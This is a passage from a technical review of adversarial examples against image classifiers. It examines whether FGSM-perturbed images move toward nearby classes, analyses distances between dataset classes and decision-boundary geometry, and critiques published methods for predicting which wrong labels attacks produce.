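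Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, attacked 19,025 photographs with PGD and a second iterative method, and collected 289,244 cases in which an image made against one network fooled another. In 59.6% of these cases, the wrong label was among the three classes that the fooled network had scored highest on the clean photograph, and in 71.1% it was among the top five. The true class is always among these top classes, so the two shares cover only two and four of the 999 wrong classes, respectively. The perturbations were large, at up to 38/255 per pixel, and were computed on a different network from the one they fooled, so these counts describe where an altered image ends up more than where a gradient step points.

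## Does the perturbed input end up near the other class?

An input can cross a decision boundary without coming near any example of the class on the other side. In the tilted linear classifier described earlier, the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the score is x₁ + 100x₂. A gradient sign step with ε = 0.01 moves an input from (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.01). The score there is −0.01, so the label changes. The input has moved only 0.01 in each coordinate and is still 1.99 from the class whose label it now has.

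"Moving toward a class" can therefore mean moving toward the class's region, which is the set of inputs to which the network gives that label, or toward the class's actual examples, which don't depend on the network.

### How far apart are the classes?

FGSM limits the max norm, so the relevant distance between two images is the largest difference at any one pixel. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes come to each other in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. The table shows the smallest distances they found, next to the ε that researchers usually allow.

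| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

From the last two collections, they left out a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels, including three pictures that were labeled once as a cat and once as a dog.

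A step of 0.031 covers at most 15% of the distance between even the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes. The average CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour in another class, and the average MNIST digit is 0.99 away, almost the full range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues used an unusually large ε of 0.25 on MNIST, but their altered test digits still lay at least 0.56 from every training digit of another class.

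If "moves toward the nearest class" means toward examples of that class, it can describe only the direction of the step, because the perturbed input moves only a small part of the way and stays much closer to the original image than to any known image of the other class.

On CIFAR-10, distance in the max norm is also a poor guide to an image's class. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the average distance to the nearest image with a different label was 0.476, almost the same as the 0.479 for the real labels. With random labels, about nine in ten images carry a different label, so 0.476 is close to the distance to the nearest image of any kind. On average, then, the nearest image from another class is almost as close as the nearest image overall. A single very different pixel is enough to put two photographs of cats far apart in this norm.

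The very closest pairs of images tend to share a class. When labels were assigned at random, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found nearly the same minimum distances and identified some of the classes involved. The closest MNIST pair is a 1 and a 7. In Fashion MNIST, the closest pair is a pullover and a coat, at 0.318. Only five pairs of classes come within 0.4 of each other. Four of them are pairs of upper-body garments, and the fifth is trousers and shirts.

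The gaps between classes make possible a classifier that stays correct under small perturbations. Yang and colleagues proved this with a rule that gives each input the label of its nearest labeled example. If a CIFAR-10 image moves by less than 0.106, half the smallest distance between classes, it stays closer to its original than to any image of another class, so its label can't change. The guarantee covers only images among the labeled examples, and the experiment with random labels suggests that the rule would label new photographs badly.

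Neural networks can also fit the known images robustly. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images, it classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.031. An ordinarily trained network had 93.81% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under the MultiTargeted attack. The classes in the dataset don't overlap at that distance, so overlap can't explain the ordinary network's failures.

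### Leaving a class without entering another

FGSM raises the loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class. In a two-class linear model, any step that lowers this probability also moves the input toward the other class's side of the decision boundary. In a nonlinear model, the input can move away from its own class without approaching another.

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) illustrate this with a two-dimensional sketch in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. They replaced the last layer of a convolutional network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares an input with examples. In the form they used, the model becomes unsure when the input resembles none of the examples. In the sketch, each class forms a separate cluster, and the classifier is confident only near the clusters. FGSM lowers the probability of the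 true class by moving a point out of its cluster. But the point can end up in empty space instead of near the other cluster, and it then keeps its label.

The same thing happens in a simple example with class A centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). Each class's logit is 5e^(−d²/2), where d is the Euclidean distance to its centre. An input at (−0.5, 0.5) belongs to A with 98% probability. B's logit is almost flat there, so the gradient points directly away from A's centre, which is also away from B. A step with ε = 1.5 moves the input to (−2, 2). The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.65 and A's probability falls to 52%, but the label is still A. The distance to B's centre grows from 4.5 to 6.3.

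If the classifier were linear with its boundary halfway between the centres, its score would depend only on the first feature. The same step would instead move the input to (1, 0.5), reducing its distance to B's centre to 3.0.

On MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of the Gaussian process network much more slowly than that of an ordinary network. A stronger attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean perturbation, never failed on the ordinary network but failed on 381 of 1,000 digits with the Gaussian process network, though Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings. When they gave the Gaussian process network large perturbations computed on an ordinary one, its probabilities moved toward an even split among the ten digits, so the altered images had left their own class without clearly entering another.

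FGSM worked much better against the Gaussian process network on CIFAR-10. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the features the network extracts from these harder images may not form distinct clusters. The sketch therefore plausibly explains some failures of FGSM, but it does not describe all curved networks.

Ordinary networks end in a linear layer, so they don't become unsure in the same way far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a maxout network's logits as ε varied, and a wrong class's logit became the highest and stayed highest over a wide range. Inputs in that range are in the wrong class's region, but that region extends far beyond the class's examples.

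### What a successful step measures

If FGSM changes an image's label at some ε, the nearest decision boundary is at most ε away. A failure doesn't show that the nearest boundary is farther than ε, because the step may have moved toward a more distant boundary, or crossed a boundary and come back, since some images regain their correct label at a larger ε.

Burfitt and colleagues use these bounds to estimate the size of a network's decision boundary. They draw 100,000 random points around the training images and count how many change label under an FGSM step of 0.002 to 0.003. This share estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. For small ε, that volume is proportional to the boundary's surface area. The estimate is too low whenever FGSM misses a boundary that is within reach of the step.

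They keep ε small partly because a one-step attack is more reliable over short distances. They expect the bound to be tighter for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The method works poorly far from the training data. After long training, many points there had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM doesn't change a feature whose gradient is zero. Such a point would count as far from the boundary even if it was close.

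FGSM measures distance in the max norm, whereas the theory of surface area uses Euclidean distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for a randomly oriented flat boundary in high dimensions, the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor. Their theorem gives a ratio of Euclidean to max-norm distance of about 0.8, which can't be right, because Euclidean distance is never smaller than max-norm distance. The proof assumes that a vector of Euclidean length 1 also has a max norm of 1. Correcting this multiplies the ratio by √n, where n is the number of input dimensions, and gives about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. Their conclusion still holds, because √n is the same for all images of a given size.

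### Fifty directions to the boundary

A single attack finds one route across a decision boundary, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many routes from the same image in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The study, led from the University of Tübingen, used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that its networks classified correctly.

Their attack uses a general-purpose optimiser instead of FGSM. It searches for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that changes the label to any wrong class, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. It then searches for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on, up to 50 directions per image. The optimiser may miss shorter perturbations, so these distances are upper bounds too.

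The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given Euclidean distance, for a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

| Network and direction | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, 1st direction | 46 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normal training, 10th direction | 12 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, 1st direction | 5 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
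| Adversarial training, 10th direction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

In the normally trained network, the boundary was within 0.25 of 98 images in the closest direction and of 89 images in the tenth closest. If the boundary is flat and the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 corresponds to a gradient sign step of about 0.0023, or 0.6/255. This step is about a fourteenth of the usual ε and about a two-hundredth of the average distance to the nearest training image of another class. A typical photograph is therefore very close to the boundary of another class's region, even though that class's training images are far away.

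Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, with most of the growth in the first few. They conclude that adversarial examples occupy large continuous regions rather than isolated pockets. However, they left out every combination that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which was up to 60% of combinations in the larger subspaces for the normally trained network. The omitted boundaries may have been further away, so the distance could grow faster than they measured.

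On MNIST, the distances grew much faster. A perturbation of length 2 was enough for about 98% of digits in the first direction but only about 5% in the tenth. For more than 95% of digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to MNIST pixels being close to pure black or white, which leaves little room to push them further toward that extreme. The evidence for a large subspace of short routes is therefore much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

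### The shape of the boundary and the classes behind it

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in networks with smooth activation functions, because a ReLU's slope changes abruptly. They found that the boundary usually curves toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, it tended on average to curve away from nearby images. Adversarial training made it flatter.

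They also found that the boundary was more strongly curved between an image and its adversarial copy than between two test images. The part that an attacker crosses is therefore not typical of the boundary between real photographs.

The 50 directions often led to different classes. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of classes with entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if the nine wrong classes are equally common. In the normally trained ResNet-50, entropy ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks, and was 1.56 for cats. An entropy of 1.56 is equivalent to an even mix of about 4.8 classes if the calculation used natural logarithms, or about 2.9 if it used base 2.

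Photographs of cats have more than one neighbouring class. But each figure combines directions from ten photographs, so some of the variety may come from differences between photographs rather than from the classes around any single one.

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50. It rose from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the neighbouring classes more varied and less closely tied to similarity in meaning. The evidence for this is weak, because entropy rose for only six classes in a larger network, a WideResNet-70. In that network, it fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cats and barely changed for ships, from 1.78 to 1.77.

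The perturbed images themselves give a different impression. To make the adversarially trained network label ships as cars, the attack added wheel-like shapes. One altered ship, with a perturbation of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. A horse with a slightly longer perturbation, 1.2, still clearly looked like a horse. A perturbation can therefore make an image look more like another class, but its length alone doesn't determine whether it does.

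### Is every input near every class?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that in an ordinary network every image lies close to the region of every class. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability.

Their estimate of its dimension, about 3,060 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, is a participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images they generated from random noise, taken along the main directions of variation, the ratio equals

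(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result is 1 if all the variation is along a single direction, and 3,072 if it is spread equally over all of them.

A simple model links this dimension to distance. If the region were a flat d-dimensional sheet in a D-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random image to the sheet would be at least (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this lower bound is about 509 for a 20-dimensional sheet and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The full distance also depends on how far the sheet extends.

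Salvatore and colleagues then measured how far gradient ascent had to move a noise image to reach each class's region in 18 networks with different levels of robustness. The moves were shorter in networks with higher-dimensional regions, as the model predicts. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. For the truck class, they also started from photographs of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. All these distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not find the shortest route.

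But the region's high dimension may be a result of how close it is to every noise image, rather than the reason it is so close. Random noise varies equally in every direction, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If a tiny change is enough to make a network label noise as a truck, the changed samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions. Consistent with this, the variances for ordinary networks cluster tightly around 0.1.

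The short distances are still evidence that an ordinary network puts an input near many classes instead of one. But a region's dimension is weak evidence of which class is closest. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images to text, with descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. The regions for both kinds of text varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, so the gibberish region was as high-dimensional as the meaningful ones.

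The distance to a perceptual manifold can also be much greater than the distance to a decision boundary. A squared distance of 600 is a Euclidean length of about 24, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation with ε = 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. Yet even the more robust networks mislabel some images perturbed within that limit. Part of the difference arises because the manifold requires 90% probability, while an input's label changes as soon as another class becomes the most probable. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, so many real photographs of trucks lie outside the network's truck manifold.

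## Can distances between classes predict the wrong label?

In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried to use the distances between classes to predict which wrong labels FGSM would produce. They began with the linearity hypothesis, noting that deep networks contain many nearly linear parts, such as ReLUs. They also assumed that an attacked input falls into a neighbouring class.

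Even if a model is linear, the wrong label need not be that of the class whose images are nearest. The easiest label to reach in a linear model is that of the class with the closest decision boundary, which depends on margins and slopes, and the distance between two classes' images determines neither. The assumption that distances predict the wrong label could also hold in a nonlinear network, so it has to be tested separately from linearity.

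Pan and colleagues measure distances in the input space, which they call "feature space" and define as the space with one axis per input feature. The network affects these distances only because Pan and colleagues sorted the clean images into classes by the labels it gave them. They therefore look for the closest-data class.

### Four distances

Three of the four measures compare class centres, where a centre is the average of a class's examples.

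- The t-SNE distance first places all the images on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep similar images together, and then measures between the centres on the map. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than it preserves the gaps between separate clusters, so this is a rough measure.
- The Euclidean distance is the ordinary distance between two average images in the full input space.
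- The cosine-weighted distance multiplies the Euclidean distance by a factor that depends on the angle between the two average images, each treated as an arrow from the origin.

The printed formula for that factor takes the cosine of a cosine. The factor is 0.54 when two classes' average images point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so it shortens the distance between classes that differ mainly in overall brightness. Multiplying by the plain cosine would have been worse, because any two classes at right angles would be at a distance of zero.

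The fourth measure, nearest-neighbour hopping distance, uses individual images instead of averages. Each image links to its few nearest neighbours in the dataset. The hopping distance from an image to a class is the smallest number of links between the image and any member of that class. The distance from one class to another is the average hopping distance from the images in the first class to the second class.

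For example, suppose each input is a single number and links to its two nearest neighbours. Class A has examples at 0, 1 and 2, class B at 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and class C at 7, 8 and 9. The example at 2 links to 1 and 3.5, so it reaches B in one hop. The example at 0 links only to 1 and 2, so it reaches B in two hops.

| Example of class A | Hops to B | Hops to C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
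| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 1.67 | 4.67 |

The printed pseudocode counts one hop fewer for anything two or more hops away, which changes the distances but not the order of the classes here.

Hopping distance doesn't depend on scale, so it can't be converted into a pixel budget. Multiplying every number in the example by ten makes each gap ten times as wide, so an attacker would need ten times the ε to cover it, but the hop counts stay the same. Pan and colleagues state as a lemma that a class fewer hops away has a closer centre. This fails for a long, thin class that begins next to A and ends far away. They avoid the problem in their proof by treating each class as a single point.

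### The forbidden distance

Pan and colleagues propose that every attack has a limited reach, which they call the forbidden distance. They calculate it as the average hopping distance between classes. They draw a map with an arrow from one class to another if the distance between them is at most the forbidden distance. They claim that an attack can change a label only along these arrows.

In the example, the average of the six distances between classes is 2.78, so the map joins A with B and B with C, but not A with C. However, the printed formula divides by the number of examples instead of the number of distances. Read literally, it gives 5.56, so the map allows every change of label. With ten classes, it would give nine times the average.

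The paper's proof that an attack can't leave the map assumes the rule it is meant to prove. As experimental evidence, the paper reports that the average distance between an image's original class and its label after the attack rose with ε but stayed below the forbidden distance on all four networks. Individual images could still have exceeded that distance. The rise also doesn't show that images moved to more distant classes, because the average counts images that kept their label as zero and so goes up as more images change label.

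### Choosing four labels

In the last step, Pan and colleagues use the map to predict wrong labels. For each true class, they give every wrong label a probability that shrinks as its distance from that class grows. They add up each label's probabilities over all the true classes and call the k labels with the highest totals the susceptible classes. In the example, B's total is 1.47, while A and C get about 0.76 each, so if k is 1, only B is susceptible. The susceptible classes are the same for every image, whatever its true class.

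Pan and colleagues tested this with FGSM on four networks. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks each had a single hidden layer. The two CIFAR-10 networks were a ResNet-32 and a simplified AlexNet, which the paper calls "ImageNet". Hopping distance performed best of the four measures, and they chose k = 4 as a compromise between a short list and a high score. The score appears to be the share of fooled images whose wrong label was on the list.

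| Images | Network | Accuracy without attack | Score with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 98% | 55.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | One hidden layer | 89% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 82% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simplified AlexNet | 72% | 94.4% |

The paper's conclusion gives 64.3% for Fashion MNIST.

All three datasets have ten classes, so a list of four labels picked at random would score 40% on average. If each true class had its own random list, drawn from the nine wrong labels, the average would be 44%. The MNIST result is 11 to 15 points better than chance, and the CIFAR-10 results are far better.

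A high score on one list of four labels shared by all classes is poor evidence that attacked images are mistaken for their nearest class. Suppose the ten classes formed five pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck, and the model gave every attacked image its partner's label. The nearest-class hypothesis would be right, yet each label would receive a tenth of the errors, and any list of four would score 40%. A score of 99.9% means that nearly all the fooled images received one of the same four labels, whatever their original class. Nearest classes could produce this pattern only if a few classes lay close to most of the others.

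Pan and colleagues' explanation for the low MNIST score fits this reading. They write that each digit in MNIST had its own set of likely wrong labels and that almost every label was susceptible. This is roughly the pattern the nearest-class hypothesis predicts, and their method did worst on MNIST.

Luck could also matter more than the 40% baseline suggests. If every error had the same wrong label, a random list of four labels would score 100% when it included that label, which happens 40% of the time, and zero otherwise. The two CIFAR-10 networks aren't independent tests, because they share a dataset and so have similar distances between classes.

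### Entropy and detection

Pan and colleagues compared the four distances by the entropy of the predicted labels. They first gave each of the nine wrong labels the same probability, then replaced these with probabilities based on distance. This lowered the entropy, most of all for hopping distance.

The entropy had to fall, because equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy. If the nine distances are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and each probability is proportional to one divided by the distance, the entropy drops from 3.17 to 2.76 bits. Shuffling the distances among the labels at random gives exactly the same drop. Comparing the entropies therefore can't test whether closer labels are more likely, because the probabilities were calculated on that assumption.

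The way the reported entropy changed with ε raises another doubt. It rose as more images were fooled and levelled off once nearly all were, which suggests that it is a sum of −P log P over the fooled images, where P is the probability the map assigned to the label an image received. That would mean a low total can come from bad predictions. With natural logarithms, the term is 0.24 when P is one in nine, an even guess, but 0.36 when P is 30% and 0.15 when P is only 5%.

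The paper also compares its scores with those of two other methods and reports that its own method performs better on CIFAR-10. It lists the other methods' scores as 79.7 and 98.8 on MNIST, and 71.5 and 92.6 on CIFAR-10. These figures match results in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017), which concerns a different task, detecting whether an image has been attacked at all. The figures in that study are AUC scores rather than accuracies. They give the percentage of cases in which a detector ranks a random clean image above a random attacked one, so guessing would score 50.

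The lower figure in each pair is for a network with ordinary training, and the higher one is for a network trained to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Both come from a detector that used only the network's confidence. Pang and colleagues also tested a better detector, which checks whether an image's internal representation lies near those of training images. Under FGSM it scored 98.8 and 99.4 on MNIST, and 99.7 and 98.0 on CIFAR-10. None of these scores can be compared with the share of wrong labels on a list of four.

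### A frog, a deer and a frog again

Pan and colleagues say that ε ranged from 0.01 to 2.0 in steps of 0.01. That would take 200 runs, but they report 20, so the upper limit may have been 0.2. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a step of 2.0 followed by clipping turns every pixel with a nonzero gradient fully black or fully white. Even 0.2 is more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It is also close to 0.212, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between training images of different CIFAR-10 classes. The table of scores doesn't include ε.

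In one of the paper's examples, the simplified AlexNet correctly labels an original CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, labels it a deer at ε = 0.1, and labels it a frog again at ε = 0.2. Pan and colleagues found other images that regained their correct label as ε increased, and they say this is why entropy eventually fell with increasing ε on both CIFAR-10 networks.

With linear logits and no clipping, an image that loses a label as ε grows can't regain it. The inputs with a given label form a convex region, so a straight line that leaves the region never re-enters it. FGSM moves the image along a straight line until pixels start to clip. The frog's return therefore means that the logits were not linear along the path or that clipping changed the path. In either case, the linear picture that motivated the hypothesis did not hold at the distances where the paper tested it.

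Large steps can also produce different labels from small ones, even if the logits are perfectly linear. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a margin of 1 against "dog" and 5 against "frog", and FGSM lowers these margins by 10 and 40 per unit of ε. The label changes to "dog" at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.133, "frog" overtakes "dog" and stays ahead. The starting margins affect which label comes first, but for a large enough step only the rates matter. A class that gains quickly under perturbations of many kinds of image can then become the wrong label for all of them.

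*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks are almost always confident far from their training data. A confident "frog" prediction at a large ε is therefore no evidence that the image has moved close to any images of frogs.

### Labels that absorb most errors

The rival explanation is that most errors fall on a few labels, whatever the true class. An early sign of this comes from images that belong to no class. In the random-noise test in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 45.3% of the MNIST maxout network's errors were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were "frog" and none were aeroplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. No attacker had moved these inputs away from a true class, so the skew reflects how the network divides up the input space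 far from real images.

Adversarial perturbations show a similar skew. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, adds the smallest extra change that fools the network on the current one, and trims the total to a set limit. With a limit of 10 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, the resulting perturbation changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network.

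They then drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph fell into separate groups, and in each group nearly all the arrows pointed to one label. They called these "dominant labels". The algorithm was not designed to target any of them.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, designed a universal perturbation to turn an image's internal representation away from its original direction, again without choosing a target. Each of the nine ImageNet networks they tested gave its most common label to between 35% and 93% of the perturbed images. For GoogLeNet and two VGG networks, that label was "brain coral". On one of the VGG networks, they also made perturbations aimed at particular classes. The one aimed at brain coral succeeded on 93.7% of images, while those aimed at ten randomly chosen classes succeeded on 73% to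 84%. So brain coral was an easier target than the other ten classes, but not by a wide margin.

A universal perturbation is the same for every image, which probably makes it more likely to produce the same label across images. FGSM computes a new perturbation for each image, so it may not have this tendency. The most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), which counts the wrong labels that untargeted FGSM produced for each MNIST digit.

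| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong label | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of altered digits (%) | 69.1 | 52.4 | 34.1 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 33.6 |

Either 5 or 8 was the most common wrong label for nine of the ten digits. On average, at least 62% of a digit's altered images became a 2, a 5 or an 8. These three labels, picked with hindsight, therefore predicted the wrong label better than the four that Pan and colleagues picked by distance, although the networks differed and the values of ε may have too.

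The errors also differ by direction. FGSM turned 57.1% of 4s into 8s but only 9.4% of 8s into 4s, and it turned 33.6% of 9s into 2s but at most 5.2% of 2s into 9s. The distance between two class centres is the same in both directions, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference. To a person, a 4 looks more like a 9 than an 8, yet only 7.9% of the 4s became 9s.

These counts may not hold at every ε. The same study reports the entropy of the labels for each digit at three step sizes. At the largest, 0.2, each digit's entropy equals that of an even mix of between five and ten labels. The counts above can't all come from that step size, because the labels for the 0s are far too concentrated. Other attacks also give different patterns. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an untargeted attack turned 53.5% of 4s into 9s, and *Exploring Misclassifications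 of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found mostly symmetric errors between pairs of classes in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks.

### Why some labels dominate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on a network that sorts one-second sound clips into twelve classes: ten spoken commands, "silence" and "unknown". They gave it a million random inputs, and it labelled every one "silence". But "silence" was never a dominant label under their universal perturbations. Nine of ten perturbations sent most of the misclassified clips to "left", "unknown" or both.

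Almost all random inputs are far from any real recording, so a label could still occupy a large share of the space near real clips. The result does show that the most common label for noise need not be the most common label for an attack. The skewed labels for noise in the 2014 paper are therefore weak evidence about FGSM.

Vadillo and colleagues propose instead that the network is more sensitive to the patterns of some classes than to others. Without using any real clips, they made small perturbations that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class, then added them to recordings. Perturbations for "left" and "unknown" changed 32.6% and 30.3% of labels on average, compared with 16.9% to 25.5% for the other ten classes, and most of the changed clips received the chosen label. "Left" and "unknown" resemble the fast-gaining class in the example with the cat, the dog and the frog.

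They also barred the algorithm from heading toward particular classes. With "left" barred, "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs. With both barred, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average share of clips with changed labels fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%. Dominance seems to depend more on close competition between labels than on a fixed property of one label.

The most common wrong label can also depend on the size of the change. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that passes every image through the same small filter. Against an ImageNet ResNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks at a low distortion gave the label "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if the labels were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. At a higher distortion, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the top five labels were the same as at the low distortion.

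### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair test would require predicting a separate distribution of wrong labels for each true class. A researcher could train several CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights and measure the distances between classes using only the training images. The researcher would then apply FGSM to the test images each network classifies correctly, raising ε in small steps up to 8/255, and record the first wrong label for each image, because labels at large ε mostly reflect which class's score rises fastest.

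Half of the fooled images would serve to fit three models of the share of errors that go from true class i to wrong label j:

- absorption only, with the share proportional to a number aⱼ that is the same for every true class;
- distance only, with the share proportional to e^(−dᵢⱼ/τ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the classes and τ sets how quickly the share falls;
- both, with the share proportional to aⱼ · e^(−dᵢⱼ/τ).

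The other half would score them by the average of −log P, where P is the probability a model gives to the label that FGSM produced. Giving nine labels equal probability scores 2.20. Unlike the entropy in the 2019 study, this score improves only if a model gives more probability to the labels that FGSM produced.

Distance matters if the combined model predicts better than absorption alone, and if that improvement shrinks when the researcher shuffles the class names in the table of distances. If shuffled distances help just as much, the real ones carry no information. Absorption matters if the combined model predicts better than distance alone. Both could matter, because a class in the middle of the data may be the nearest neighbour of several others and also absorb their errors.

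The barring experiment offers a second test. If most of the errors are labeled "frog", the researcher can remove the "frog" logit from the loss and from the choice of label, then repeat the attack. Under the nearest-class hypothesis, images of cats, ships and horses should move to their own next-nearest classes. If absorption is the main cause, most of them should move to the same new label, as the sound clips did.

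Training several networks on the same images can test whether distances between classes predict the wrong label. The distances between the images are the same for every network, so they predict the same wrong labels, apart from small differences in how the networks classify clean images. If one network's errors are mostly "frog" and another's are mostly "bird", those distances can't determine the label.

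## Are similar classes easier to push into each other?

A similar class could be easier to reach in two senses. A classifier might mislabel attacked photographs of cats as dogs more often than as trucks, which can be measured by counting the wrong labels. It might also take a smaller perturbation to change the label from cat to dog than from cat to truck, which can be measured with targeted attacks. Most experiments that compare pairs of classes used attacks other than FGSM, so they are only indirect evidence about FGSM.

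### How much the target matters

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner measured how large a perturbation was needed to reach the easiest wrong class, a randomly chosen one and the hardest. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For targeted FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target label, and counted the attack as a failure only if no ε worked. The table gives the average max norm of the successful perturbations and, in brackets, the success rate.

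| Images and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
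| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |

For ImageNet, the paper heads the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely", although its text describes them as estimates from 100 random target classes.

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the hardest target class requires a change per pixel 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as the easiest. When they minimised Euclidean length instead, the ratio was 1.9 on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on ImageNet. Similarity between classes may not explain all of this difference. Even if no class were closer than the others on average, the change needed would still vary between targets for any given image, so each image would have an easiest target.

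The choice of target matters far more for FGSM than for an iterative version of the attack, which reached at least 99% of random targets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. FGSM succeeded on 51% of random CIFAR-10 targets, so a single step can reach about 4.6 of the nine wrong classes for a typical image, however large the step. The figure is about 3.8 of nine on MNIST and about 20 of 999 on ImageNet.

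*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) comes closer to testing the hypothesis because it fixes the target classes before the attack. The targets are the runner-up class, a random class and the class the network considers least likely. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, over 500 images for each of the small networks and 100 for each ImageNet network.

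| Network | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.50 | 2.01 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

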